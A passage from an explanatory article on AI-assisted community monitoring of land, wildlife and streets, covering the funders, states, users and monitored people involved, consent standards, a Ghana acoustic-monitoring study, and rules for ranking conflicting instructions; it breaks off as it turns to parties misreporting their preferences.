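# Whose instructions community monitoring AI should follow when funders, states and users disagree

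## What community monitoring AI does and who has a claim on it

Community monitoring AI detects or predicts rule-breaking on land, water or streets for a local community. The rule might be a hunting ban, a grazing boundary, a no-fishing zone or the law against stealing cars. These systems combine sensors (such as cameras, microphones, satellites or GPS collars), software that analyzes the data, and people who act on the results.

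Those people rarely own the whole arrangement. A foreign foundation may have paid for the cameras, a wildlife agency may have the power to arrest people who appear in the pictures, and rangers or village volunteers do the daily work. A *principal*, a term from economics, is a party that a system acts for and whose instructions it should follow. *Multi-principal alignment* is the problem of making one system act acceptably for several principals whose aims conflict.

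People instruct a camera in a forest mostly by changing its settings, rather than by writing sentences as they would to a chatbot. The settings determine what the software flags, how high a score a picture needs before the camera sends it, and whose phone receives it. That may be changing. Jake Wall, a co-founder of the wildlife platform EarthRanger, said in *How EarthRanger uses AI to help protect endangered species* (Kirkman, 2026) that managers could soon describe the analysis they want in ordinary words and have an AI agent write the code.

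### From sensor to sanction

*Mitigating human–wildlife conflict and monitoring endangered tigers* (Dertien, Negi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 trial in India that shows the first half of the chain. The researchers fixed pen-sized cameras, sold as TrailGuard AI, to trees along forest trails. Movement triggers the camera, which takes four images, and a model on the camera's chip scores them for the presence of a tiger or a person. Most triggers are false, such as moving leaves, and the software does not send those pictures. If a score passes the threshold, the camera sends the photo over the mobile network to an email or messaging account, which took 30 to 42 seconds in central India. The message is an *alert*, an automated notice that something of interest is present, or likely to be present, at a place.

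Up to that point, people have chosen the site, the threshold and the recipients, but no one has judged this particular event. Then a forest official looks at the photo and decides whether to send a team, warn a village or do nothing. The model's score indicates only whether the photo shows a person, so the official has to work out whether that person is allowed to be there. In Dudhwa Tiger Reserve, one camera photographed the same group of men on two nights, carrying a gun and knives both times and a dead deer on the second night. Officials identified the men from the photos and opened an investigation.

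*The tech inside Uganda's militarised conservation state* (Oluka, Schramski and Ngwenya, 2026) reports that collars, drones, hidden cameras and microphones in Uganda's national parks send information to regional command centres, which pass it on to a hub in Kampala. Rangers patrol and make arrests. In February 2026, before a magistrate in the country's Wildlife Court, a ranger used location records from EarthRanger to place five suspects at the scene of an elephant killing. The wildlife agency's head of prosecutions says it succeeds in more than 80% of cases where it has such evidence, but those may have been its stronger cases anyway.

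So machines do most of the early steps in monitoring, and people do most of the later ones. *The rising tide of conservation technology* (Lynam, Cronin and colleagues, 2025) says that human analysts "ultimately decide if a response is required". Although most of its authors work for organisations that build the tools, the paper warns that automated systems could trigger enforcement without accounting for local context. Some responses already happen without a human decision. One camera platform, wpsWatch, automatically switches on lights and alarms to drive animals off. Human review can also miss local context. For sites without round-the-clock staff, wpsWatch offers remote volunteers who review anonymised camera feeds, and they are unlikely to know that the man on the path owns the next field.

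The official also sees only what the filter lets through. Dertien and colleagues call their tiger detector highly accurate because its median score was 0.988 across 61 tiger events, but that score measures the model's confidence in the tigers it detected and doesn't show how many it missed.

### The main kinds of system

The first four rows below draw on the review by Lynam and colleagues.

| Kind | What the software does | Main weakness |
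|---|---|---|
| Camera traps | Sorts motion-triggered photos into people, vehicles and species | Narrow view; theft; many false triggers |
| Acoustic sensors | Picks out gunshots, chainsaws and engines, at up to about 1.2 km | Misses snares, traps and poison |
| Drones | Helps find people, animals or fires in ordinary and thermal images | Many countries allow flights only within the pilot's sight |
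| Satellite deforestation alerts | Flags places where tree cover has gone | Cloud; gaps between images; legal and illegal clearing look alike |
| Patrol prediction | Ranks places by the chance of finding snares or poachers | Learns from records of where rangers happened to walk |
| Licence plate readers | Reads the plates of passing cars and checks them against a list | Misreadings; out-of-date lists |

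The last kind belongs mainly to towns and residents' associations. Unlike a gunshot detector, it typically records every driver, wanted or not. Camera traps on village paths record walkers in much the same way.

### SMART and EarthRanger

In conservation, two free software platforms connect these sensors to patrols. A group of conservation organisations created SMART, the Spatial Monitoring and Reporting Tool, in 2011. It is mainly a patrol log in which rangers record snares, carcasses and the people they meet, and managers analyse the records afterwards. EarthRanger dates from 2015 and belongs to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle. It shows collared animals, vehicles, rangers and camera detections on a live map. Kirkman reports that EarthRanger grew out of a program Wall wrote during the elephant-poaching crisis of 2012, which sent a text message when an elephant's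 collar had not moved for five or six hours, a useful alert that doesn't require machine learning.

Mongabay's *Flagship conservation platforms SMART and EarthRanger join forces in new tech partnership* (2026) reports that SMART is used at 1,200 sites in more than 100 countries and EarthRanger at more than 900 sites in more than 80. Kirkman's later figure for EarthRanger is 90 countries. WCS's *The SMART Partnership and EarthRanger Announce New Global Alliance to Transform Conservation* (2025), the launch statement for their alliance, claims more than 2,000 areas for the two together. That is close to the sum of the two site counts, and many organisations use both platforms, so the statement probably counts some places twice.

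The SERCA alliance is merging SMART and EarthRanger into one product. SMART will disappear as its functions move into EarthRanger, which will take the SERCA name. EarthRanger's director told Mongabay in early 2026 that the gradual rollout should begin before the end of the year. SERCA's named members are Ai2 and eight conservation organisations, including the Wildlife Conservation Society, WWF and the Zoological Society of London. None is a community or Indigenous body, though communities are among the product's intended users and will also get its default settings.

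### The parties and where their aims part

At least six parties matter in deciding whom a system should serve: the community, the funder, the state, the users, the developer and the monitored people. *Users* are those who work with the system day to day, such as rangers, village monitors and control-room staff. *Monitored people* are everyone the system records or makes predictions about, whether or not they belong to the community.

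In the Indian trial, 26 villagers came to a workshop about the tiger cameras. They wanted fewer cattle killed, and the village head asked whether the cameras could warn of leopards too. Forest staff, who met separately, also wanted to warn villagers, but their list of uses included monitoring livestock grazing where tigers were active. Cameras that might protect cattle also photograph herders, and three within 300 metres of a village were already sending daily pictures of people grazing cattle or gathering forest products. The leopard request largely required a change of settings, and the researchers picked up leopards and bears by lowering the detector's threshold for animals. That decision lay with the *account holder*, the party with administrator rights, which can change settings, grant access and write standing instructions.

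Funders tend to want results they can report. Oluka and colleagues found that the US government gave Uganda $2.7 million between January 2024 and August 2025 for work that included surveillance technology, drones and AI tools. The largest grant, about $1.35 million, paid for specialists in digital evidence against wildlife trafficking. More digital evidence does not address the complaints that a councillor near Murchison Falls National Park described to the same reporters. The councillor said residents complain most about brutal rangers and about having a single court for all wildlife cases, which makes it hard to follow a relative's trial.

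The state is concerned with security as well as protecting elephants. Uganda's army supports the rangers, and Bashir Hangi, the wildlife agency's spokesman, says the army's presence helps keep armed rebels out of parks along the border. Rosaleen Duffy, a professor at the University of Sheffield, warns that security forces working with wildlife agencies want everything a monitoring system records.

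Community monitoring AI also monitors some of what its users do. A ranger may welcome a live map of patrols because it can bring help if they are injured, but resent that it also lets a manager see who stopped walking at noon.

Developers benefit from collecting more photos. Parris-Piper, Dressler and colleagues (2022) note in *Automating violence?* that each photo uploaded to Wildlife Insights, a platform Google built with conservation groups, can help train its species-recognition models. Developers therefore lose potential training data when a village chooses to keep its footpaths out of the pictures.

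Among the monitored people, twenty-year-old Charles Oyaka told Oluka and colleagues that rangers arrested him in December 2025 while he was grazing cattle on family land beside Murchison Falls, and then beat him. His father says a court released him for lack of evidence. Nothing in the account links the arrest to an alert, so it is evidence about enforcement around the park and only indirect evidence about AI. Hangi says the agency flies its drones over the park, not over communities.

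### Paying, commanding and being affected

These parties' claims differ in kind, and adding them up as if they were shares in a company goes wrong quickly.

Paying for a system gives a funder a claim to have the money spent as agreed. That claim ends with the grant, and the funder can withdraw at any time. A state agency's legal power doesn't depend on the grant. Uganda's Parliament made the wildlife agency a paramilitary body in 2019, and the agency would keep that status if every donor removed its cameras. But legal power has legal limits, which a court can enforce.

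People can be affected by monitoring without funding it or having legal authority over it. Lynam and colleagues describe a marine park in the Republic of Congo that used satellite vessel detection to plan 18 of its 40 patrols over eight months. Crews intercepted 60 vessels, of which five were industrial trawlers and 55 were small-scale fishers' canoes. This ratio doesn't prove the patrols were unfair, because canoes were also a target and presumably far outnumber trawlers. But the patrols mostly stopped small-scale fishers, who can't opt out the way a donor can.

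The political scientist Elinor Ostrom offers a finer vocabulary in her chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009). With Edella Schlager she split ownership of a natural resource into five rights:

- access, the right to enter
- withdrawal, the right to harvest
- management, the right to regulate use and make improvements
- exclusion, the right to decide who may enter
- alienation, the right to sell or lease any of the others

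A herder may hold the first two rights by custom, and a village council may hold the first four. A donor usually holds none. But a donor that insists on an alert for every person on a forest path, followed by a patrol, is helping to decide who may enter, and so is in practice exercising an exclusion right it doesn't have.

### Three degrees of community control

"Community monitoring" can mean almost anything from a fishing club's own logbook to a foreign-funded camera on a footpath. Danielsen, Enghoff and colleagues (2021), in *The Concept, Practice, Application, and Results of Locally Based Monitoring*, grouped 107 environmental monitoring systems into five categories according to who designs the system, collects the data, interprets them and acts on them. Their work covers monitoring in general and not AI in particular. For AI a coarser division into three will do:

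- The community runs the system. Local people choose what it detects, read the alerts and decide on the response.
- The community staffs the system. Local people maintain cameras or walk patrols, while an outside body sets the targets and interprets the data.
- The system merely sits on the community's land.

Some cases fall between these categories. Danielsen and colleagues report that in many Indigenous guardian programmes, scientists design the monitoring and analyse the data, but local people decide what to do about the findings. These programmes fall somewhere between running and staffing. The Indian tiger cameras fall between staffing and mere placement. The researchers planned to employ a villager to help maintain the cameras, but alerts went to officials, who passed on to village leaders the ones they thought worrying, and did not do so quickly. Where the purpose is to catch poachers,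 Dertien and colleagues advise training only forest staff, because poachers who learn where the cameras are will avoid them.

Much of the field evidence on AI comes from systems that communities staff or live beside but don't control. State agencies or conservation organisations controlled the systems in Dudhwa, at Murchison Falls and in the Congolese marine park. They also controlled those in the cases on Palawan Island in the Philippines that Parris-Piper and colleagues use to argue that such technology may intensify surveillance of Indigenous people, though the researchers acknowledge that the cases don't demonstrate clear causality. Findings about alert times should carry over well to a village running its own cameras, since a mobile network works the same for everyone, but findings about arrests, trust and abuse probably won't, because they depend on who gets the alert and what that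 person can do with it.

### Ostrom on monitors

The best-known reason to care about that difference predates AI and comes from the research of Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. She studied commons, which are resources such as pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that many people use together. Her group collected case studies from historians, anthropologists and engineers and found that some users, though not all, wrote workable rules, watched one another and punished rule-breakers at their own expense. These cases contradicted the biologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 argument that users would ruin such resources unless an outsider imposed a solution.

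Ostrom looked for particular rules that the lasting systems shared and couldn't find any, but she did find eight broad principles. The fourth, in *Governing the Commons* (1990), is that those who monitor the resource and its users "are accountable to the appropriators or are the appropriators". An appropriator is anyone who harvests from the resource. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on her work says that insiders do monitoring and enforcement better than outsiders.

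This may be partly because, as she also found, people follow rules that require sacrifice as long as they believe most others do. A neighbour who patrols the pasture and talks about what she saw strengthens that belief. A hidden camera that sends footage to a distant office may catch more offenders without strengthening it.

The finding is limited because it comes from a pattern across case studies, not an experiment, and many of the cases concern groups with an established claim to the resource. Hangi argues for armed rangers because people who want ivory come with guns, and nothing in Ostrom's work suggests leaving a village watchman to face them alone. But most of the people in front of a village camera are cutting firewood or moving cattle, and her principle applies fairly directly to them. For it to hold, the people who set the camera's threshold and receive its alerts must be accountable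 to the herders in the pictures, who need some way to question them and, if necessary, replace them.

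## Deciding whether to install it and who can consent

Much of that accountability depends on what people settle before anyone buys a camera. A community, or an outside body that wants to monitor its land, can take the first decision in five steps:

1. State the problem in a sentence that someone could check later, such as "outsiders are felling rosewood on the eastern ridge".
2. Ask whether solving it requires recording people, and whether the benefit justifies the intrusion.
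3. List everyone the system will record, including people it isn't looking for.
4. Seek consent from them, or from whoever can properly speak for them, and stop if they refuse.
5. Fix a date for reopening the decision, with removal as one of the options.

An organisation should write down what a monitoring system is for before asking people to consent, because they can't meaningfully agree to a system whose purpose isn't written down. It should also decide whether it needs cameras before buying them, because it is unlikely to conclude afterwards that it needs none.

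### Seven principles for conservation surveillance

The steps draw largely on *Principles for the socially responsible use of conservation monitoring technology and data* (Sandbrook, Clark and colleagues, 2021). Each author drafted a list of principles, and the group merged the lists at a one-day workshop, then invited comments on WILDLABS, an online forum for conservation technology. They call the resulting seven principles provisional and ask others to test them. The list reflects informed judgement rather than evidence that projects which follow it do better.

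They first ask users to acknowledge that monitoring devices can affect people. In practice, this means asking for every deployment whether the device could record a person even by accident, as a microphone for birds or a camera for deer could.

The next two tests, necessity and proportionality, come from human rights law. Surveillance is necessary if no less intrusive method would achieve the same goal, and proportionate if its likely benefits justify the harm it may do to people's rights and interests. Users therefore need to define a purpose, and to repeat the tests if they later want to use the devices for something else. Sandbrook and colleagues think saturating a protected area with sensors would rarely pass these tests.

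Sometimes the less intrusive method is obvious. Satellite images, for example, can show forest clearing without showing anyone's face. *Exploring local perceptions and drivers of engagement in biodiversity monitoring* reports a survey of 65 people in Mexico's Selva Lacandona who were paid for protecting forest. They ranked satellite images first among four tools for monitoring the state of the forest, but low on most other criteria, including how easy they are to learn and use. A community that chooses the less intrusive tool may therefore depend more on outsiders to run it. A device can also be made less intrusive. *Future of Edge AI in biodiversity monitoring* (2026) recommends that devices filter out and delete any human voices or images they pick up inadvertently. This works for counting birds, but a camera meant to catch poachers has to keep its pictures of people.

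The third principle is to assess every likely effect on people, including how benefits and harms differ between groups. Most residents may welcome cameras that put a minority at risk, and people a park once evicted may react badly to any surveillance by that park. Sandbrook and colleagues also want users to consider rangers, some of whom find tracking devices distressing. Deciding not to install anything should always be an option.

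Users should then engage with the people the system may observe or affect, and seek their free, prior, informed and ongoing consent. Sandbrook and colleagues allow exceptions, notably for law enforcement, but otherwise call deployment without consent "ethically questionable". They admit it may be unclear who has the authority to consent.

The fifth principle, transparency, has the most concrete instructions. Users should put signs in local languages at the entrances to the area and in nearby public places, and mark each device with the organisation's name and a phone number or email address. The signs needn't reveal where every camera is. Users should also decide in advance what they will do with a photo of a crime. In an earlier survey by Sandbrook and other colleagues, more than half of the camera-trap researchers who had photos of illegal activity had given them to the authorities, although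 most of those projects were not designed to detect people. Only 27% of participants had a plan for such situations.

Respecting people's rights and vulnerabilities means finding out how they use the place before choosing camera sites. In some villages beside protected areas in India, people use the forest as a toilet. A camera there may push them to new spots where they are more likely to meet a bear. Part of the evidence for this principle was unpublished fieldwork in 2021. The last principle is to protect data by collecting only what the purpose requires and deleting it when it is no longer needed.

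Researchers often seek much narrower permission. For *Predator in proximity*, a study of tigers in central India, the state forest department approved the camera traps, and the researchers considered further ethical clearance unnecessary because their sampling was "non-invasive". They explained the cameras to local stakeholders and deleted photos that compromised people's privacy. Jeon and Lim, in *A year-long camera-trap dataset for assessing spatial occurrence and diel activity*, likewise had a permit from the Korea Forest Service and explained why they needed no approval from an animal-care committee. They used pictures of people only to measure human disturbance and published none that could identify anyone. Both teams took some care over privacy, but "non-invasive" refers to the cameras' effect on animals, and a landowner's permit doesn't show that people passing the cameras agreed to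 be photographed.

No official standard yet fills this gap. In a resolution adopted at its congress in Abu Dhabi, IUCN (2025), the global union of governments and conservation organisations, noted that it had no union-wide policy on AI and asked for a working group to draft one. Sandbrook helped develop the resolution, according to the University of Cambridge Conservation Research Institute's *AI and conservation resolution adopted at the IUCN World Conservation Congress*.

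### Free, prior and informed consent

*Free, prior and informed consent* is a community's agreement to a project, given without pressure, before the project starts and with knowledge of its effects. Its best-known source is the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. The Declaration isn't legally binding, but it has weight as an authoritative statement of human rights (Environmental Law Institute, *International and Regional Consultation*, 2024). Newing, Arreguin Prado and colleagues nonetheless call consent a legal requirement for conservation that may affect Indigenous peoples and certain other groups (*Conservation and human rights*, 2024).

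*Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, an advisory body, gives the fullest account of how both can be true. According to this study, the Declaration creates no new rights but applies to Indigenous peoples' situation rights that already exist in binding treaties, chiefly the right of peoples to govern themselves and the right to be free from racial discrimination.

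The Expert Mechanism defines each term in "free, prior and informed consent". Consent is free if nobody intimidates or manipulates the community, and if its members choose their own representatives and help direct the consultation. It is prior if talks start while the project is still being designed. It is informed if people learn, in a language they understand, how large the project is, how long it will last, whether it can be reversed and what harm it might do. For a monitoring system, that information would have to include who receives the alerts and what the recipients can do to the people who appear in them.

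How much agreement a project needs depends on its effects. A project that would significantly and directly affect people's lives or land requires their consent, and those people should have a major role in judging how large the impact is. A permanent network of cameras that brings armed rangers would affect people far more than a week of recording birdsong.

The right to give this consent belongs to the people as a whole, acting through its own institutions, so no individual member can consent for a village. The village's agreement to cameras also doesn't establish that a particular resident agreed to be in the pictures. Some projects seek both collective and individual consent. In *Weaving ways of knowing in practice* (2024), researchers planning wildlife cameras with Magnetawan First Nation in Ontario obtained approval from the nation's Lands Department and from each person they interviewed.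 Interviewees could withdraw at any time, and the researchers visited each of them to check their quotes before presenting the results. That individual consent covered the interviews, but a project would need a further step to get consent from people who walk past the cameras.

Under UNEP's *Core Human Rights Principles for Private Conservation Organizations and Funders* (2024), organisations and funders should accept a people's refusal. States have slightly more discretion and may restrict some rights where this is necessary and proportionate. The Expert Mechanism puts the burden of proof on states, and Newing and colleagues add that they must first have tried every means of negotiating an agreement. IUCN's members used softer language in *Core human rights principles for private conservation organisations and funders* (2025), where they "noted" the UNEP principles and called for consent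 "as appropriate", which leaves open who decides when it is appropriate.

A common complaint is that the consent process is reduced to getting a signature. Mali Ole Kaunga, a Laikipia Maasai who directs the organisation IMPACT, said at UN meetings on Indigenous issues in 2025 that governments and companies typically want to tick the box and move on, High Country News reports. The written standards do not permit this. The Expert Mechanism describes a process that runs from planning to follow-up, in which the parties set dates for review and renewal and the community consents to each relevant part of the project. Newing and colleagues describe a procedure in which the community can refuse at several stages: when someone first requests a consultation, when the consultation plan is ready, and after the information sessions and the negotiation over benefits and safeguards. If the community refuses,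 the procedure calls for halting the activity and documenting the outcome. But a funder with a fixed start date has a strong incentive to treat the community's first agreement as final.

Consent can also come too late. Human Rights Watch found that the Southern Cardamom project in Cambodia, which sells carbon credits for protecting forest, had been active for 31 months before it consulted the Indigenous Chong people. By then officials had brought eight Chong villages into a national park. Wildlife Alliance, which runs the project with the environment ministry, calls the report "fundamentally misleading" and says in The Phnom Penh Post's *Wildlife Alliance response allegations regarding Southern Cardamom REDD* that local people had fully consented to land-use planning between 2003 and 2012. Even if they had, agreeing to a land-use map is different from agreeing to a carbon project that didn't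 yet exist. The dispute did not involve AI, but the same reasoning applies to a village that once accepted a wildlife survey and now finds cameras on its paths.

### The acoustic study in Ghana

The most detailed account of consent to a monitoring technology is *Building trust with marginalized communities in participatory acoustic monitoring through dynamic consent* (Longdon, Acheampong and colleagues, 2026), which describes people who consented formally and then resisted.

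Between March and June 2022 the researchers worked with a community of about 200 people, mostly farmers, at the edge of the Bosomtwe Range Forest Reserve. They planned to install AudioMoths, small devices that make sound recordings, which software can search for animal calls. Joycelyn Longdon, a doctoral researcher at Cambridge with family roots in Ghana, followed the local custom for entering a community. After the chief accepted the project, Longdon presented it on a large poster at a community meeting and answered questions, and the community gave its collective consent. From the 67 people who volunteered for interviews, the team chose 15 men and women of different ages. Before each interview the team told participants that they could refuse to be recorded or leave at any time, and all but one agreed to be recorded.

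Problems began within the first six interviews. People asked what the research was really for and said the interviews felt like interrogations. Some warned others not to take part, and some gave short, quiet answers, which in many African cultures can signal disagreement. Longdon and colleagues describe a period of intense resistance, with withdrawal and at times aggression towards the researchers. They trace much of it to the community's past experience. The only conservation researchers people remembered had come looking for a rare species, shown them pictures of it and told them to keep away from its nesting site. State forest officials seldom involved the community in decisions.

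Longdon rewrote the interview questions. Her co-author Emmanuel Acheampong called a second community meeting, at which people could change the project or end it. They let it continue with the new questions. From the completed interviews the team drew four themes that shaped whether people trusted the work:

- Questioning: people asked about surveillance and the law. One wanted to know whether the device would record their conversations. Another asked about a hunter who kills an animal while servicing it: "will he be in trouble with the forest guard?"
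- Agency: people wanted to operate the devices themselves.
- Proof: they wanted to handle the equipment and hear what it recorded.
- Knowledge: they saw the recorder as a chance to learn, for example which species lived in the forest and how many there were.

The team had not planned any workshops before arriving, but ran two in response to these themes. Ten men and six women came to the first. They took an AudioMoth apart, and a hunter led the group to a spot they had chosen for a 15- to 30-minute recording. Many had suspected that identifying animals by sound was a cover story for hidden cameras, so the team played bird calls for them to identify. The team then opened a new recording on a laptop and showed how different sounds appear in a spectrogram, a picture of sound over time.

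Three hunters and a farmer then placed two recorders in the forest for a week, choosing sites away from heavy foot traffic. The researchers treated this as a trial to help the community decide, not as the start of monitoring. At the second workshop, people tried the analysis steps by hand. They argued over whether two slightly different spectrograms of one species' call should count as a match, which led to a discussion of how machine-learning models separate matches from non-matches. Longdon and colleagues call the whole process *dynamic consent*, meaning consent that is reopened as a project proceeds, so people can change or withdraw it.

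The process also changed what the software was for. In *The Future of Conservation Lies in Justice-led Technology*, Longdon recalls showing people two kinds of analysis, one trained to find particular species and one that groups similar sounds without labels. The first is more popular among researchers, but the community wanted to understand the variety of species in the whole soundscape, and this set the direction of her later work.

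The project had consent from the chief, the meeting and the individuals, yet many people still objected, so completing the formal consent steps does not prove that people accept a project. The study covered one community, with twelve core participants and no comparison group, so it can't show how often resistance follows formal consent or how well workshops resolve it. The second meeting, the new questions and the workshops came close together, so nobody can say which helped most. The people who praised the project at the end were speaking to the researchers who ran it.

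The result also carries over only so far. These recorders were for wildlife, and the team could earn trust by showing that they had recorded only wildlife, which isn't possible with a system meant to catch hunters. A spectrogram also can't settle the question about the forest guard, which would require a commitment from the guards themselves.

Revisiting consent matters more for AI than for older equipment, because a system can change without anyone touching the device. In the Indian tiger trial, researchers began detecting leopards by lowering a threshold. A later update might let the same camera recognise faces. Some changes should therefore prompt a review before the scheduled date, such as a new purpose, a new recipient of alerts or a model that can identify more than the old one.

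### Who speaks for a community

A chief can answer a request for consent quickly and may have a customary right to do so. In Ghana the chief's approval was a proper start, but the researchers didn't learn from it what hunters feared. Officials can also easily overstate what leaders said. In a Kenyan case over a forest reserve on community land, the judge found that leaders whom officials had allegedly consulted had in fact objected, according to The Standard's *Over 18,000 survive eviction as court declares forest gazettement illegal*.

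An assembly hears from more people. *Diversity and conservation of mammals in indigenous territories of southern Mexico* describes camera traps in 18 Indigenous communities where both the local authorities and the residents endorsed the monitoring. Elected monitors, such as those whom Indigenous communities in Peru chose to check deforestation alerts, know the system best, but they have a stake in keeping it, and being elected to do the monitoring doesn't authorise them to consent to it on everyone's behalf. A federation of communities can afford a lawyer and negotiate with a ministry or a large funder, but it is the furthest removed from the places where the cameras will be installed. The Expert Mechanism leaves the choice of representative to the people concerned, and tells states and companies to check that any organisation claiming to speak for them has a mandate.

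In January 2025 a Kenyan court held that the conservancies in two wards of Isiolo county were unconstitutional because officials and the Northern Rangelands Trust had set them up without due public participation (Kenya Law, 2025). Residents had brought the case, but other residents protested against the ruling, and Mongabay's *Kenyan court orders two community wildlife conservancies shut down* (2025) quotes an elder who promised to fight it. The Trust then failed to have the judgment suspended while it appealed, according to Nation.Africa's *Blow to Northern Rangelands' quest for Isiolo conservancies*.

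In September 2025 another judge revoked the title of the Kamuthe conservancy in Garissa. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2025) reports that he accepted Kamuthe's registration as a community but found that turning part of its land into a conservancy was unlawful because it lacked public participation and environmental approvals. A community's valid registration therefore does not make every decision about its land lawful. Neither case involved AI, but a camera network approved in the same way would have the same weakness.

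All four kinds of representative may fail women who gather firewood. Sandbrook and colleagues report that women are the main collectors of forest produce in northern India, so they meet the cameras most often, yet few attend village consultations. A chief may never ask them, and an assembly may count their absence as agreement. Men may also hold the monitors' posts and the federation's seats. The harm that cameras did to women at Corbett Tiger Reserve suggests that a vote of the whole village isn't enough protection. A better arrangement is for the women to meet separately, at a time and place that suit them, and to have the power to keep cameras off particular paths.

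Hunters' consent is a different problem because some hunters are the people the system is meant to catch. Researchers who only study hunting can protect them. *Subsistence hunting impacts wildlife assemblages and functional ecology in tropical forests* reports that each participating hunter in Cameroon consented individually, after being promised anonymity and no negative consequences. An enforcement system can't make that promise, and giving every poacher a veto would defeat its purpose. But hunters can reasonably expect a say in the rule before anyone enforces it, particularly where custom allows what the state forbids. An assembly gives them that say better than a chief does, provided no forest guard is present. A federation may be better placed to press the state to change its law.

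When some members have private deals with loggers, a few people may steer the decision. Loggers can bribe one chief more cheaply than a whole assembly, and a monitor they pay could keep sensors off the track their trucks use. Requiring people to declare their interests and having several people choose the sensor sites would help, and a federation can supply reviewers from other villages. Outsiders who suspect that loggers bought a refusal should still be slow to dismiss it. The Expert Mechanism holds that a people should resolve such tensions itself, under its own laws.

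Neighbours and migrants usually have no vote in any of these bodies. The Kamuthe petitioners said the conservancy had denied pastoralists their grazing. Radio Free Asia's *Indigenous minorities criminalized in Cambodia's flagship carbon offset* reports that the project's managers told an auditor they assumed local communities' participation was "entirely voluntary" because those communities had no land rights in the project area. But people without land rights have the least power to avoid a project on the land they use.

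WWF extends the right to consent to local communities with customary rights to land, which would cover some herders. For everyone else, UNEP asks organisations to consult anyone their activities may harm, from the earliest stages. Neighbours would then get notice, a hearing and a way to complain, but they could not veto the installation. The same would apply to drivers who pass a town's licence plate reader, because nobody could ask each of them for consent. Where consent is impossible, the tests of necessity and proportionality are the main protection left, so a community should apply them more strictly.

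### When protection is urgent

The strongest practical objection to consultation is that it takes time some animals and forests don't have. The Ghana team spent a field season on it and got one week of recordings from two devices. If poachers are killing the last few rhinos in a reserve, the population could be lost during a season of workshops, and the poachers may gain the most from the delay. Sandbrook and colleagues accept that a genuine crisis may justify more extensive surveillance, though they warn that declaring a crisis is a political act.

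McKalee Steen and Magali de Bruyn, in a 2026 commentary for Mongabay, reply that nobody can rush relationship building to get results sooner. That is probably true, but it doesn't protect the rhinos in the meantime. A more practical reply is that skipping consent can waste more time than it saves. The Isiolo conservancies lost in court. AFP's *Controversial Cambodia carbon credit project reinstated* (2024) reports that the Cambodian project spent more than a year under review before the body that verifies its credits reinstated it, though its reinstatement weakens the point somewhat.

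The whole system is also rarely urgent. Collars on rhinos and satellite images of the forest can go ahead while people discuss the cameras on their footpaths. If a camera truly can't wait, the organisation could install it only at the threatened site, tell the community that day, and remove it after a few weeks unless the community agrees to keep it. Under the stricter standard of Newing and colleagues, even that would be hard to justify on Indigenous land before negotiation has failed. The case for an exception is strongest when the loss would be irreversible within the time that consultation takes, and it weakens the longer the organisation has put off starting that consultation.

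## Ranking instructions that conflict

Consent settles whether a community has a monitoring system, but the system's principals can keep disagreeing about what it should do. A village that agreed to cameras may want patrols along its maize fields, while the foundation that paid for the cameras wants patrols around the rhinos. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) points out that turning many people's wills into a single decision requires an aggregation function, meaning a rule for combining them. The paper takes no position on which rule is right, but it suggests that for a system with local effects, the wills combined should probably be those of the people it affects.

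### Four rules and an invented example

Suppose a village, a foundation and a wildlife agency must choose one of three patrol plans for the dry season. Each party scores every plan from 0 to 10, where 0 means the plan is no better than having no joint patrols.

| Plan | Community | Funder | State | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm edge | 10 | 3 | 2 | 15 | 60 |
| Rhino area | 2 | 10 | 7 | 19 | 140 |
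| Mixed | 7 | 7 | 3 | 17 | 147 |

C, F and S are the three parties' scores. The simplest rule is to choose the plan with the largest sum, C + F + S, which is the rhino area. Unlike a show of hands, a sum takes account of how much each party cares. But it assumes that a point means the same thing to everyone, and no instrument can check that. If the village had scored from 0 to 20, doubling its scores, the farm edge would win with 25, against 24 for the mixed plan and 21 for the rhino area.

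In bargaining theory, multiplying the parties' gains avoids the problem of units. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that a fair bargain maximises the product of these gains, (C − c) × (F − f) × (S − s), where the small letters stand for what each party would get if the talks failed. In the example these are all zero, so the mixed plan has the highest product, 147. Doubling one party's scale doubles every plan's product and leaves the ranking unchanged. Multiplying also penalises lopsided plans, which is why the community's score of 2 lowers the rhino area's product so much.

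The result depends on what each party would get without an agreement. If the agency could get 1 point by patrolling alone, the products would become 30 for the farm edge, 120 for the rhino area and 98 for the mixed plan, and the rhino area would win. Bargaining therefore favors the party with the best alternative to an agreement, which is rarely the village.

A *priority order* is a rule that determines whose instruction prevails when two principals conflict. The top party's favourite wins, and the next party's scores only break ties. With the community on top, the parties patrol the farm edge. The rule is easy to write down and check, but it doesn't account for how strongly everyone else feels. Compared with the mixed plan, patrolling the farm edge gives the community 3 more points and the other two parties 5 fewer in total.

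The last option is to set a minimum score, or floor, for one party and then apply another rule to the remaining plans. With a community floor of 5, the parties choose the plan with the largest C + F + S among those where C is at least 5. This rules out the rhino area, and the mixed plan beats the farm edge by 17 to 15. A veto is a cruder version that lets a party reject a plan without giving a number. Floors and vetoes work only if there are few of them. If all three parties had a floor of 5, no plan would qualify, because the state gives the mixed plan only 3.

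A floor suits community monitoring better than a plain sum, mainly because a sum lets small gains to many distant people outweigh large losses to a few local ones. If a million donors each gained a hundredth of a point from the rhino plan, their 10,000 points would outweigh the 2,000 lost by a village of 200 people who each lost 10. A floor prevents that and still gives weight to the wishes of the funder and the state, which a strict priority order makes nearly irrelevant.

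None of these rules protects people whose scores are left out of the table. Suppose herders from the next valley graze in the rhino area every dry season and would score the farm edge 5, the rhino area 0 and the mixed plan 4. Adding their scores changes the sums to 20, 19 and 21, so the mixed plan wins instead of the rhino area. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that a system can work almost perfectly for one group of principals and still be misaligned because serving them harms others. One of LaCroix's examples is predictive policing, where the communities that the software affects most have the least access to ways of correcting it.

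### What happens when parties misreport

The parties know which rule is in force, and under three of the four rules somebody in the example can gain by lying.

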